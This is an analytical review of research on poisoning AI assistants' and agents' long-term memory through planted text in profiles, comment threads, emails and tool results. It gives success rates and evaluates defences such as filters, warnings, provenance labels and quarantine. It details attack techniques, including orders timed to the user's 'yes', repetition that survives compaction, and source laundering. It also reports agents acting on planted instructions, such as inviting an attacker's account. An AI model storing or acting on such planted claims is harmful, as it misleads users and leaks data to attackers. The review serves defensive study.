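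The gap between GPT-5.5's 2% and DeepSeek's 64% is far larger than chance could explain. Allowing for sampling error, the ranges are about 1% to 3% for GPT-5.5 and about 57% to 70% for DeepSeek. Most of the gap arises at the storage stage, where the two models differ by a factor of 19, compared with 1.6 at the use stage. So for text like this review, the strongest protection observed in the study was not saving the claim.

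The estimate also depends heavily on the design. With a separate writer that never sees the page, DeepSeek's estimate falls from 64% to about 4%, and every other model's is below 3%. Counting only strong influence would lower the original estimates to 1–2% for GPT-5.5 and 53–57% for DeepSeek.

Each of these figures assumes that the assistant reads the page and that the user later raises the topic, which many users would never do, so none of them is the share of readers whom a comment would affect. Each is also for a single planted text in a single session. A thread in which several accounts repeat the same claim might succeed more often. Pulipaka and colleagues acknowledge that repeated exposure could increase success, but they did not test it. The figures are for assistants with only the defences in their normal instructions, and some defences that the team added brought the storage rate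 close to zero.

### Retests on live websites

The team also tried its attacks by hand on the companies' public websites. ChatGPT and Claude each stored the planted claim in 24 of 25 attempts, Kimi in 22 and Gemini in 16. In some runs, Gemini responded that it had saved a memory, but none appeared in the user's list.

A success rate of 24 in 25 looks alarming, particularly for Claude, which stored only 6.5% of the optimised agent instructions in the main trials. The explanation is that the team retested only attacks that had already worked in its own software. If s is the storage rate in that software, a the success rate on the website for attacks that had worked there, and b the rate for attacks that had failed, then the general rate on the website is

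sa + (1 − s)b

The retest covered only attacks that had succeeded the first time, so the success rate for retrying the failed ones is unknown. For Claude, all 6 of the retested agent instructions succeeded, which gives an overall rate of about 6.5% (0.065 × 1) plus whatever the untested failures would add. For behaviour claims, 18 of 19 succeeded, and the same calculation gives about 61%. Both figures assume that the retested attacks were typical of the successful ones.

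The retest shows only whether the researchers' software behaves like the real products. It seems to for ChatGPT and Claude, at least when planted text gets through. This makes the storage rates for those two more credible, which matters because they were measured using instructions pieced together from leaks. The agreement is weaker for Gemini, whose memory tool the team had to invent. The website tests stopped once a memory had been stored, so they don't show what the live products would do with it later.

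There appear to be no published results from the same tests on newer models. GPT-5.5 stored slightly more claims from reviews than GPT-5.4 and used retrieved claims more often, though both differences are within the margin of error, so there is no sign that newer models resist better by default. Changes to the products may matter more than changes to the models. The team modelled ChatGPT as an assistant that saves notes during a conversation, and left out dreaming, OpenAI's background process. Nobody appears to have reported whether dreaming would store a claim from a review, and the swap test suggests that a change of this size could greatly raise or lower the rate.

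## Experiments on agents that browse and keep their own notes

Agents such as OpenClaw and Hermes save notes on anything that looks useful for later work, so they may be more likely to store a claim about a stranger than the assistants in Pulipaka and colleagues' tests. How often they do so depends heavily on the agent. When Dash and colleagues gave both agents material that contained a plausible falsehood but no command, Hermes stored the falsehood in 64.5% of cases and OpenClaw in 8.3%, although both ran on the same language model.

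### One model in two agents

The comparison comes from MPBench, a benchmark of 3,240 cases. In each case, an agent does a task, such as dealing with an email, using material that contains one planted text. After the session, a language model checks whether the agent's memory contains the planted claim in any wording. The user then asks a related question in a new session, and the same model looks for signs that the agent's response follows the claim. Each class of planted text has 600 cases, except harmful steps in skills, which have 240 and apply only to Hermes. Both agents used GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, and kept their default memory settings.

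The later-effect rates below cover only the stored claims. The "Overall" columns multiply the storage rate by the later-effect rate to give the share of all cases in which the planted text changed a later session. The paper does not report this share.

| Planted text | OpenClaw: storage | OpenClaw: later effect | OpenClaw: overall | Hermes: storage | Hermes: later effect | Hermes: overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
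| Order to remember something | 18.3% | 44.2% | 8% | 42.7% | 86.3% | 37% |
| Order that waits for the user's "yes" | 67.9% | 13.8% | 9% | 76.0% | 92.8% | 70% |
| Claim repeated so that compaction keeps it | 45.1% | 11.3% | 5% | 85.2% | 69.9% | 59% |
| Plausible fact | 8.3% | 5.9% | 0.5% | 64.5% | 42.1% | 27% |
| Invented record of a past task | 31.7% | 11.7% | 4% | 73.3% | 35.5% | 26% |
| Harmful step in a skill | n/a | n/a | n/a | 58.3% | 61.7% | 36% |
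| Average | 34.3% | 17.4% | 5% | 66.7% | 64.7% | 43% |

A bio that makes a false claim in ordinary prose is closest to the plausible facts tested, which changed a later session in about 0.5% of cases on OpenClaw and 27% on Hermes. A thread in which several accounts say the same thing is closest to the repeated claims, which did so in about 5% of cases on OpenClaw and 59% on Hermes.

Hermes's standing policy leads it to save to memory more often than OpenClaw does, and its compaction starts at 2,200 characters, which a dozen ordinary comments could fill. Hermes puts its memory into the model's standing instructions at the start of every session, so a stored claim is always in context. According to Dash and colleagues, OpenClaw's notes are consulted only when the model initiates a search. For plausible facts, the differences in saving and retrieval mattered about equally. Hermes stored these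 claims about eight times as often as OpenClaw, and the stored claims affected later sessions about seven times as often.

Hermes has no separate retrieval step, so its later-effect rate in practice measures how often the model uses a stored memory that is already in its context. The model acted on 42% of the plausible facts and about 90% of the orders. If it would use plausible facts equally often in OpenClaw, then OpenClaw retrieved only about 14% of those it had stored (0.059 / 0.421). This is a rough estimate, because OpenClaw stored only about 50 plausible facts and roughly three had a later effect. An agent that seldom retrieves its notes also gets little benefit from the accurate ones.

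None of the seven task types involved social media. Prewritten text stood in for web pages, emails and Slack messages, and it came with an instruction to treat it as untrusted. Products seldom give a model such a clear warning, so real storage rates could be higher. They could also be lower, because a live page would surround the planted text with other material.

### Posts and comments on a copy of Moltbook

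Moltbook is a Reddit-style social network that opened in January 2026. Its members are mostly AI agents, many of them built on OpenClaw. The most direct experimental evidence on social media text comes from *Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). The researchers made an isolated copy of Moltbook and planted false claims in posts with comments underneath. The claims contained no commands, and the researchers traced them into memory and then into a new session.

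In these experiments, the agent read threads without the user asking it to, whereas Tenable's attack on ChatGPT required someone to ask for a summary or a search. OpenClaw has a feature called heartbeat, which wakes the agent at intervals to check things like email, news feeds and social platforms. By default, heartbeat runs in the same session as the user's chat, so whatever the agent reads is still in context when the user next writes. If the agent finds nothing that needs attention, the software hides its reply from the user.

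Zhang and colleagues wrote nine false posts. Three recommended a version of a real software package that has a known security flaw. Three promoted a fictional cryptocurrency service with a hidden weakness over a safer rival, and three cited academic papers that do not exist. Five agents read the posts. All ran on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, but their instructions gave them different personalities. Each agent then got a related task, such as advising which version to install. An answer counted as wrong if it recommended the flawed option without mentioning the risk, or treated an invented paper as real.

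The first experiment took place within one session, so it did not involve long-term memory. The team varied whether a moderator had written the post and whether every comment agreed with it. The comments mattered more. Posts from ordinary accounts still had substantial influence when all the comments agreed, but influence fell sharply when at least one commenter expressed doubt, even for posts by moderators.

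An attacker with several accounts can fake agreement but usually can't stop other people from replying, so a false claim may be less likely to succeed in a busy thread where somebody is likely to object than in a quiet one. The experiment compared unanimous comments with comments that included some doubt, but didn't test the post without comments, so it's unclear whether agreement strengthened the claim or doubt weakened it.

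The agent's personality also made a large difference. When a moderator had written the post and every comment agreed with it, the agent told to be bold gave wrong answers 61% of the time, compared with 17% for the one told to be sceptical. Users choose these personalities themselves, probably without thinking of them as a security setting.

### From the thread into memory

Two further experiments tested whether the claims lasted. The agents read a planted post during heartbeat, under the most persuasive conditions from the first experiment, and then did unrelated work. Next, the user asked them to save their notes, in one of four ways that never mentioned the post. The team then started a new session and gave the agents the related task. In one experiment, heartbeat sent the agents straight to the planted post. In the other, they browsed a growing feed that began with 20 posts, one of them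 planted.

Each row of the table covers 45 runs per experiment (five agents and nine posts). The wrong-answer figures are shares of all runs and come from tests without web search.

| User's request to save | Single post: stored | Single post: wrong answer later | 1 post in 20: stored | 1 post in 20: wrong answer later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Casual hint to note anything interesting | 26.7% | 17.8% | 8.9% | 4.4% |
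| Polite request to save what it had learned | 40.0% | 24.4% | 17.8% | 11.1% |
| Instruction to save everything important | 64.4% | 42.2% | 13.3% | 6.7% |
| Request to review the session and save useful findings | 91.1% | 75.6% | 28.9% | 17.8% |

The first row is a control. Without a request to save, no agent stored a claim or gave a wrong answer in the new session, so the wrong answers in the other rows almost certainly came from memory. This result fits *What Do AI Agents Talk About?* (2026), which reports that posts from the real Moltbook's feed enter only an agent's temporary context, and that at each heartbeat the agent encounters the site as if for the first time. However, the experiments show that an innocent request from the user to save something is enough to let posts poison memory.

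The abstract's figures of 91% for storage and 76% for later influence come from the last row of the single-post experiment. The request in that row was to go through everything in the session and save it to a named memory file, and few users would make such a thorough request. A casual hint seems more typical, and in a mixed feed it led to a wrong answer in only 2 of 45 runs.

Hiding the post among 19 others reduced wrong answers mainly because the agents stored the claim less often. Across the four kinds of request, they stored it in 100 of 180 runs when they read the post alone and in 31 of 180 when they browsed the feed. Wrong answers fell from 72 to 18. If only stored claims led to wrong answers, 72% of the claims stored from the single post had a later effect, compared with 58% of those stored from the feed. Zhang and colleagues conclude that claims from a mixed feed also influenced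 behaviour less reliably once stored, but a difference of this size could easily be chance. The individual figures for the feed are also imprecise. The 17.8% in the last row is 8 runs out of 45, which is compatible with a true rate between about 9% and 31%.

With the strongest request and a single post, access to web search in the new session reduced wrong answers from 76% to 42%. The improvement was smallest for software, from 80% to 60%, even though the agent could have found the flaws in public security advisories. It was largest for the fictional cryptocurrency services, from 73% to 20%, perhaps because finding no trace of them made the agents more cautious.

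The stored claims had a much greater effect here than in MPBench, where only 6% to 12% of the claims without a direct order later influenced OpenClaw. One possible reason is a difference in how OpenClaw read its memory. Zhang and colleagues describe it as loading its main memory file at the start of each session, while Dash and colleagues describe it as searching its notes on demand. The two teams also used different versions of OpenClaw and different models. OpenClaw's low rates in MPBench may not apply to every installation.

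The copy of Moltbook had no real members to challenge a post and no moderators to remove it. The same model served as agent and judge, although the team checked a sample of its verdicts by hand. The tests used the OpenClaw release of 24 January 2026. In February, a developer proposed removing uneventful heartbeat checks from the session's record, and a later update removed them. Zhang and colleagues expect the wider problem to remain as long as background reading and chat share a session.

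### Planted text in emails and tool results

Experiments on other kinds of text have produced storage rates close to 100%, partly because some agents don't select what to keep. In *When Agents Remember Too Much*, Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026) built an office assistant that writes every incoming email and calendar invitation to memory. They tested it with five memory systems and four models, including GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The planted texts mostly stated false facts, such as a colleague's new email address, or made polite requests. On average, the assistant stored about 98% of them and later acted on about 60%. They did not test emails that notify a user of a new comment, but the design they describe has no step that would treat these differently from other email.

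The same attack was much less successful when Zang and colleagues tested it, along with other attacks, on three agent frameworks with Mem0, one of the memory systems in the original study. Mem0 stored the attacker's claim in 34% to 38% of cases, and the claim affected a later answer in 27% to 31%. In the original study, Mem0's storage rate must have been at least 90% for the overall average to reach 98%. Zang and colleagues' agents found the planted text among three results from a tool while answering a question, and Mem0 then selected what to store. The planted text did not compete with other texts in this way in the office assistant's memory, which probably explains much of the gap.

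Text that Zang and colleagues refined automatically on their own copies of the systems worked better. On average across 12 combinations of agent framework and memory system, all with GPT-5.4, the agents stored 76% of the claims, and 73% of all attempts affected a later answer. Without planted text, the agents gave the answer the attacker wanted 0.35% of the time. The tests used general tool results, not the forum posts or product reviews that the paper lists as possible carriers.

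A commenter normally can't know which assistant will read a comment, so it matters whether one text works on many systems. Zang and colleagues' refined text changed 71% to 72% of later answers on the systems they had prepared it on, and still changed 66% to 69% on systems that partly differed from those. This is less reassuring than Pulipaka and colleagues' finding that a change of setup could nearly stop an attack. However, Zang and colleagues had refined their text to work on several systems, which most commenters would not do.

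How a system stores text also affects the risk. *MemPoison* found that memory that keeps passages intact was the most vulnerable of the types it tested, and that memory that breaks them into separate facts was more resistant. Promptfoo's *Observation Poisons Agent Memory*, a catalogue entry about a security study, describes web agents that store text intact, as a raw history of earlier tasks. *MemPoison* also found that text from tools or other agents corrupted behaviour more often than text from the user. An agent that reads comment threads would receive most of the risky text through a tool.

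### Effects over many sessions

Most of these experiments check a single later session, but a personal agent might run for months. In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) ran agents through 155 sequences of tasks in office work, travel, banking and Slack. Each task was a separate session, and all the tasks in a sequence shared one memory. The team planted one instruction in a tool result, usually in the first session, and tracked it through five open-source memory systems. The main tests used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna.

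In sequences that stayed within one field, and with text the team had not refined, four of the systems stored at least part of the instruction 98% to 99% of the time, and Mem0 did so 61% of the time. The agents then followed it in 8% to 21% of later tasks. Much of the loss occurred at retrieval. A-MEM retrieved the instruction in 90% of later tasks, the highest rate, and Graphiti in 33%, the lowest. In one banking run, Graphiti had stored the instruction word for word, but its search returned only short facts that left it out. Even when the instruction was in their context, the agents followed it less than a quarter of the time.

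In longer sequences that mixed the four fields, agents with four of the memory systems followed the instruction less often after 30 further sessions than in the first 10. The exception was Letta, which always keeps a core section of its memory in context. Agents using Letta followed the instruction at a steady rate of about 15%.

A planted memory can also produce new ones. An agent that acts on a false instruction may record what it did, and that record then supports the same behaviour in future. With A-MEM, 40% of the sessions that retrieved any planted content retrieved at least one of these later entries, and 8% retrieved only later entries. The agent might therefore keep following the false instruction even after a user finds and deletes the original note.

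Some poisoned memories take effect only when a particular event triggers them. *When Malicious Instructions Persist* (2026) describes an attack in which an agent stores a rule while answering a question about an outside source. The rule has no effect until the user asks the agent to create a calendar event, and the agent then invites the attacker's account. Some of the University of Calgary's simulated attacks were delayed in the same way, and a test that ends when the agent finishes reading a thread would miss them.

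### Whether a full memory protects the user

Laboratory agents often start with an empty memory, which could inflate the results because a planted claim has no other memories to compete with. In *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026) raise this objection to MINJA, an earlier attack whose developers reported storage rates above 95% and success rates above 70% on most of their tests.

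Sunil and colleagues tested the attack on an agent that answers questions about hospital patients. The false memory made the agent look up one patient's records under another patient's number. With an empty memory, the attack succeeded 62% of the time on GPT-4o-mini and 53% on Llama 3.1 8B. When the team added six genuine entries to the memory, two of them about the patient in question, the success rates fell to 7% and 0%.

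Six entries are too few for volume alone to explain the fall. This agent retrieved at most three entries at a time and chose them by similarity of spelling. The two genuine entries contained the same patient number as the later question, so they could easily take most of the three places. With Llama, the agent still retrieved the false entries almost every time, but the model followed the correct examples. The test covered only one pair of patients. The attacker was another user who shared the agent's memory, so the result applies only loosely to a stranger's comment.

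For a more realistic test, Yang and colleagues repeated their mixed sequences after loading about 50 sessions of real conversation (around 500 messages) into each memory system.

| Memory system | Stored at least part | Retrieved, share of later tasks | Followed, share of later tasks | Followed at least once, share of sequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 97.6% | 38.0% | 4.7% | 31.5% |
| Graphiti | 100% | 5.3% | 1.5% | 12.9% |
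| Letta | 96.0% | 7.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Mem0 | 47.6% | 19.4% | 2.6% | 21.8% |
| Memora | 96.8% | 44.2% | 5.3% | 45.2% |

The genuine history barely affected storage but greatly reduced retrieval. With Letta, retrieval fell from 56% to 8% of later tasks, and the agent never followed the instruction. Letta had been the most persistent system when its memory started empty. Yang and colleagues suggest that the existing entries influenced what Letta promoted to its core section, so the planted text usually did not get a permanent place.

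The last two columns suggest quite different levels of risk. With Memora, the agent followed the instruction in only about one in 19 later tasks, but it did so at least once in nearly half of the sequences. The share of sequences is more relevant when a single act is enough to do harm, such as sending a document to the wrong person. For biased recommendations, the share of tasks may be a better guide to how much the advice the user receives has changed.

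Zang and colleagues loaded 1,000 genuine memories into each system, including the correct answers to the test questions, and their refined text still succeeded 73% of the time. This seems to contradict the protective effect, but their later questions were always about the subject of the planted claim, while Yang and colleagues counted every later task, including many in unrelated fields. Zang and colleagues had also refined their text against a similarly full memory, so it was well suited to competing with genuine memories.

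These results suggest that a large memory protects the user mainly when it holds genuine entries relevant to the same question. Someone who has often discussed running shoes with an assistant probably has several true preferences in memory that would compete with a false one. The same person may have nothing in memory about physiotherapists except the note about Helen Tarrant, the fictional physiotherapist from earlier. When their knee hurts, that note would have little competition, however many entries the memory holds on other subjects. Nobody appears to have tested this with claims from real profiles, but it suggests that a crowded memory would have the least effect on false claims about little-known people and accounts.

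## Tests of defences against planted memories

Several defences stop most planted text that contains a command. No published test appears to show that any of them can block a false but ordinary-looking claim in a social media profile while keeping the true claims beside it. The tests used documents, emails and stored conversations, so how well the defences work on profiles and comment threads can only be inferred.

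The bio of Helen Tarrant, the fictional physiotherapist, is a useful test case. It gives her correct opening hours and falsely claims that the city's running clubs refer injured runners to her. A user would want an assistant to remember the hours but not the referrals, although both are short factual statements by the same person on the same page.

### Filters on incoming text

An assistant can screen a page before its main model reads it. Dash and colleagues tried four existing prompt injection filters on planted texts from MPBench and on harmless texts. PromptArmor, which uses a large language model to find injected instructions, performed best. It caught 67.67% of the planted texts and wrongly flagged 1.00% of the harmless ones.

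| Filter | Strong-signal text caught | Weak-signal text caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptArmor | 84.44% | 42.50% | 1.00% |
| CommandSans | 68.33% | 28.34% | 45.00% |
| PIGuard | 51.67% | 18.34% | 0.33% |
| DataFilter | 28.86% | 10.74% | 53.33% |
| PromptArmor, adapted to memory poisoning | 74.45% | 42.34% | 2.67% |
| CommandSans, retrained | 72.78% | 43.33% | 8.67% |
| PIGuard, retrained | 48.33% | 46.66% | 5.33% |

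PromptArmor's overall figure corresponds to a mix of three strong-signal texts for every two weak-signal ones (0.6 × 84.44 + 0.4 × 42.50 ≈ 67.7). For bios that make plain false claims, the weak-signal figure, 42.50%, is the better guide, but it may still be too high because the weak-signal group also includes texts such as invented records of past tasks.

Retraining on examples of memory poisoning made PIGuard much better at catching weak-signal text, but made it slightly worse at catching commands and caused 16 times as many false alarms. Adaptation did not improve PromptArmor. Dash and colleagues conclude that the weakness is structural and does not come from the choice of model or training data.

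A filter built for prompt injection detects features of the wording, such as an order addressed to the model or a request to remember something. Tarrant's sentence about the running clubs has none of these features. The sentence would be the same if the clubs really did refer runners to her, so a filter can't tell from the page alone whether it is true and would need other information about the clubs.

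Karunanidhi (2026), in *Utility Under Attack*, supports this argument with a test on Aegis, a memory product from his own company. Aegis screens everything it stores in four stages, which together caught 83% of indirect prompt injections. Karunanidhi then gave it 360 plain false statements written as ordinary conversation, such as a wrong number of Spotify playlists. Aegis caught none of them. This result is compatible with a true detection rate of at most about 0.8%. It is more credible because vendors have little reason to publish such a result about their own product.

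Torres and colleagues found a similar gap with emails. PromptArmor, running on a ChatGPT model, caught 85% of the planted texts containing direct orders but only 6% of those containing false claims or polite requests. DataFilter caught none of either kind. The percentages are rough because there were only 16 attack scenarios, but the difference is too large to be due to chance.

False alarms matter more when planted text is rare. If one page in 1,000 contained weak-signal planted text, then out of 100,000 pages PromptArmor would flag about 42 of the 100 planted ones and about 1,000 harmless ones, so only 4% of its alarms would be correct. Users lose many legitimate answers if an alarm makes the assistant refuse to read the page, but they lose much less if it only stops the assistant from saving anything.

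Pulipaka and colleagues tested two detectors designed for memory poisoning. One is a document scanner, a separate language model meant to find and remove the planted passage before the assistant reads the rest. Gemma-4-26B was the best at locating the passage, with a score above 0.96. Removing one passage deprives the user of less content than blocking a whole page.

The other detector uses activation probes, which are small classifiers trained on the numbers a model computes internally as it processes a document. With as few as 125 training documents, the probes achieved an AUROC above 0.95, meaning that a probe would score a document with planted text higher than one without it more than 95% of the time. A probe trained on one model did no better than chance on another unless the team first aligned the two models' internal representations, which brought the AUROC to between 0.74 and 0.85.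 Probes require access to a model's internals, so only the companies that run ChatGPT and Claude could use them on those models.

Both detectors were tested on text that tried to make the assistant save something. Pulipaka and colleagues suggest that the probes pick up how the model processes that attempt. Tarrant's bio makes no such attempt, so the probes might have nothing to detect.

### Warnings at the decision to store

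A company can also leave the page unchanged and instruct the assistant to be careful about what it saves. Pulipaka and colleagues compared three ways of doing this, testing each with the text they had optimised to make the assistant store it.

The plain warning is a short addition to the assistant's standing instructions. It says that outside content may be deceptive and should not change memory unless the user confirms the information. The optimised warning began as a similar text, which an automatic process revised over many rounds. In each round, a second language model received examples of attacks the warning had failed to stop and legitimate requests it had blocked, and proposed a better version. The third method, marking, puts tags around outside content and tells the assistant not to form memories from anything inside them.

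The table gives storage rates for false claims about the user when the assistant writes its own memory.

| Model | No added defence | Plain warning | Optimised warning | Marking | Marking and plain warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 21.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 96.8% | 0.0% | 69.6% | 16.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 94.6% | 1.2% | 4.6% | 1.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
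| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 86.6% | 6.2% | 4.8% | 3.4% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 96.2% | 89.4% | 0.4% | 78.8% | 68.2% |

The same plain warning stopped every attack on Gemini and almost none on the two GPT models. Marking worked well on GPT-5.5 but poorly on GPT-5.4, its immediate predecessor. A company therefore can't assume that a defence that worked on one model will work on another, and it would have to repeat the test after each update. Some defences worked less well against text adapted to them, most of all the optimised warning on Kimi K2.6, where the storage rate rose from 6.2% to 64.6%.

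It is less clear how much the warnings reduce the assistant's usefulness. Pulipaka and colleagues found that models with either of the two warnings still saved a memory when the user directly asked for one. A direct request is the easiest case, and the test doesn't show whether an assistant would still remember, without being asked, which physiotherapists it had shortlisted, or why.

It is also uncertain whether any of these methods would stop Tarrant's claim, since the tests used text that asks the assistant to save something. The nearest evidence comes from MPBench, where the planted text in the web, email and Slack cases came with an instruction to treat it as untrusted. The Hermes agent stored nearly two thirds of the plausible facts, although that figure also covers cases without the instruction, and the instruction didn't forbid saving. A model that strictly obeyed the marking rule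 would save nothing from Tarrant's bio, which would keep out the referrals but also lose the opening hours.

### A scoring policy for memories

Torres and colleagues designed AM-Sentry, a defence for the office assistant in their experiments. A language model scores each candidate memory on several questions, and a fixed formula turns the scores into a decision. A second check screens memories when the assistant retrieves them. The storage policy has three levels of strictness.

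The middle level uses four scores from 0 to 1: how useful the memory is (u), how reliable the information is (r), how far the source is identified and trusted (o), and what type of content it is (t), where an instruction scores 1 and a fact scores 0. The system stores the memory if

0.6u + 0.4r > 0.4 and t(1 − o) < 0.6

For a plain fact, t is 0, so the second condition holds no matter who wrote it, and only the first condition determines whether the system stores it. If the model rates Tarrant's claim as moderately useful (0.5) and of low reliability (0), the sum is 0.3 and the system rejects it. If the model rates its reliability as medium (0.5), the sum is 0.5 and the system stores it. Her opening hours would probably get similar scores, so the policy would tend to store both claims or reject both.

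The strictest level uses seven scores and rejects a memory if it could change the agent's behaviour in a harmful way. It then combines the other scores, including those for the trustworthiness of the source, contradictions with other memories and whether anyone could verify the claim. If Tarrant's claim got 0 for source and verifiability and full marks for everything else, its final score would be 0.6, above the threshold of 0.4. It would then pass unless the model recognised it as potentially harmful. The harm is easier to recognise in the emails used in the test, because a false new address for a colleague could obviously send confidential messages to the wrong person.

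The strictest policy reduced the average storage rate for planted emails containing false facts or polite requests to 15% with GPT-5.4-mini, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Gemini-2.5-Flash. The rate without a defence was about 98%. Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, could not apply the checklist reliably and let through 77%. With the retrieval check added, the average end-to-end success rate of attacks was below 12% with the three larger models and 20% with Llama, compared with about 60% across all models without a defence. Torres and colleagues also tested A-MAC, an existing policy that admits memories based only on their expected usefulness. It admitted 84% of the planted texts on average, presumably because a false address looks as useful as a true one.

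One rule in the retrieval check could separate Tarrant's two claims by dropping unverifiable claims from untrusted outside sources. A user can verify her opening hours by phone but would have trouble finding out whom the running clubs recommend. The rule would need an intact record of the source, and it would also drop some claims that users want, such as a person's preferred name. Torres and colleagues report results only for the check as a whole, so the effect of this rule alone is unknown.

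AM-Sentry reduced the agents' usefulness only slightly in tests. The agents processed a simulated working week of 32 emails and calendar events, then answered questions and carried out tasks based on it. In the configurations where the main agent's answers got worse, their overlap with the correct answers fell by 0.01 to 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. The main agent chose the right tool about as often as without AM-Sentry. ExpeL, an agent that stores records of past tasks instead of facts, lost more usefulness as the policy became stricter.

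These results may understate how much useful information the defence would reject if the assistant read social media. In the published examples from the simulated week, every sender is a colleague, so a policy of distrusting strangers would reject little, whereas nearly everyone in a comment thread is a stranger. The attackers in the test also didn't know about the defence, and Torres and colleagues chose the weights in the formulas by intuition.

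### Provenance labels

A system can label each stored memory with its source, such as the user or a web page, and give less weight to memories from untrusted sources. The memory writer has to preserve that label, and in Tarrant's case it dropped the phrase "according to her profile". *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) therefore proposes that the software determine a memory's authority from the platform's records, not from the memory's wording. Dash and colleagues also recommend recording each memory's origin and filtering untrusted text during compaction, but they did not test either measure.

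Karunanidhi measured what labels can achieve when they are correct. Aegis ranks memories by a weighted sum of two things, their similarity to the question (s) and the trust level of their source (p):

score = as + bp

An untrusted memory outranks a trusted one if its lead in similarity exceeds b/a times the difference in trust. With Aegis's default weights, a lead of more than 0.175 was enough. The false statements resembled the test questions so closely that they had a lead of 0.32, and the labels made no detectable difference.

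Karunanidhi then raised the weight on trust until the defence worked. The penalty for an untrusted memory became 0.245, while similarity could add at most 0.45 to a memory's score. An untrusted memory therefore needed a similarity lead of about 0.54 (0.245 / 0.45) to outrank a trusted one. Few memories of any kind could achieve that.

| Test | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| Original memory, no false statements | 85% |
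| False statements added, no defence | 30% |
| Most untrusted memories harmless, no defence | 32% |
| Most untrusted memories harmless, stronger weight on trust | 70% |
| Correct answers found only in untrusted memories, stronger weight on trust | 4% |

In the last row, the system retrieved none of the memories that contained the answers to its 120 questions, and it got only five right. The same problem would arise if a user asked when Tarrant's clinic opens and the assistant had learned the hours from her bio. The stronger weight would keep her false claim from influencing advice about a knee, but it would also make the assistant retrieve trusted memories only loosely related to the question instead of her opening hours.

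Adjusting the weights more finely would not solve this, because Tarrant's two claims come from the same source and so have the same label. The assistant can use the label to decide how cautious to be about both claims, but not to work out which one is true. In the earlier access-control experiments, adding "a user states" to a stored note did little to stop models from acting on it, which suggests that a label may not make them cautious. Karunanidhi's tests avoid that problem by applying the label in software.

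As an alternative, Karunanidhi proposes, but has not built, a limit on how many of the memories an assistant retrieves can be untrusted. This could help when several accounts repeat a claim in a comment thread, because the limit would apply to all the copies together. It would help less against a single false bio, which needs to be only one of the retrieved memories.

Labels can also become wrong, because an attacker may be able to turn untrusted text into an apparently trusted memory by getting the agent to summarise it, getting a trusted tool to repeat it, or creating fake agreement between sources. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) calls this laundering and tests five classes of defence against it on eight models. Defences that judge a memory by its content failed in 68% of laundering attempts. Defences that trace how a memory was derived failed in 47%, as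 they coped with fake agreement but not with summaries or repetition by a tool.

The defence proposed in the same paper ties a memory's authority permanently to its original source. In tests, it stopped every direct and laundered attack and allowed every legitimate action. Each decision takes about a millionth of a second, compared with about two seconds for asking a language model. The result is relevant to social media because fake agreement is easy to produce in a comment thread. But the check applies when an agent is about to act on a memory, so while it might stop an agent from booking an appointment because of Tarrant's bio, an ordinary answer that recommends her might never trigger it.

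### Quarantine, confirmation, contradictions and expiry

Many proposals add further controls on stored memories, but few have measured results. The security company Forcepoint published one such proposal in August 2026. In *Beyond Prompt Injection*, Faizan proposes giving every candidate memory a risk score. The score would rise if the memory contained phrases such as "from now on", involved unfamiliar contacts, conflicted with existing memories or concerned sensitive subjects such as payments. The system would then reject a high-scoring memory, quarantine it, mark it as untrusted or ask the user about it.

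This is a proposal with a short demonstration program, not a tested defence. In the demonstration, an unconfirmed memory starts with 25 points, each suspicious feature adds 25, and the agent refuses to use a memory with 50 or more. Tarrant's claims show the difficulty with fixed rules like these. The note "Helen Tarrant treats the running clubs' knee injuries" has no suspicious features and passes. A true note that her booking line opens at eight would be refused, because the word "booking" counts as suspicious and brings the score to 50. The full proposal also considers the source's reputation, but this would raise the score of both notes.

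A system that quarantines a memory stores it but doesn't use it until the user or another source supports it. Quarantining everything from strangers' profiles would stop Tarrant's claim. It would also hold back the opening hours, but that may matter less than it seems, because the assistant can reread the bio when the user needs the hours and would then see who was making each claim. What a user tells the assistant directly is harder to replace, but a quarantine for outside text wouldn't affect it. Nobody appears to have measured how much usefulness such a system would lose.

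How well user confirmation works depends on what the user sees. If an assistant asks whether to remember that Tarrant treats the running clubs' injuries, a user who has just read the same thing in its answer has little reason to refuse. The question would be more useful if the assistant also gave the source and said that nobody else had supported the claim. A vague question can make matters worse, because a planted order can be set to take effect when the user next says something like "yes". In MPBench, such orders were among the most successful attacks on both agents. Frequent questions might also train users to approve everything.

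A contradiction check compares a new memory with existing ones. It helps most when the user already has a true memory stored on the subject, such as who their regular physiotherapist is. An assistant that has no memories about local physiotherapists would find no conflict with Tarrant's claim. If a false memory is stored first, the check can protect it by flagging a later correction as a conflict. Legitimate changes, such as a clinic's new address, can trigger the same conflict as false claims. AM-Sentry includes a contradiction check and handled changed deadlines and meeting times in its tests, but again the published results do not isolate the check's effect.

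Expiry deletes memories after a set time. If a question about knees has a chance h of coming up in any week, the chance that it comes up at least once before a memory expires after T weeks is

1 − (1 − h)ᵀ

If h is 2%, the chance is about 65% over a year but only 8% over four weeks. Early expiry would therefore prevent most of the harm from Tarrant's claim, but it would reduce the value of a true memory on the same subject by the same proportion unless the system kept trusted memories longer.

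*Forget to Improve* (2026) reports the closest measured result, for agents with limited memory on small devices. The agents discard the entries they score as least valuable, based partly on where each entry came from. Attacks succeeded about 80% of the time when the score ignored an entry's origin, but never when it included origin, even with 15 planted entries. The few planted entries that got into memory mostly disappeared within three rounds, while genuine ones stayed. But the scoring also penalises entries that read like instructions, and Tarrant's claim does not read like one. Some attacks succeeded again when the attacker could forge an entry's origin.

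### Safer memory and useful memory

The design of a memory system affects its safety even without added defences. Yang and colleagues left tests of defences to future work, but they measured how well each of their five memory systems recalled ordinary information. Some runs began with a memory full of harmless conversations, and at the end of these they asked each system a question about those conversations.

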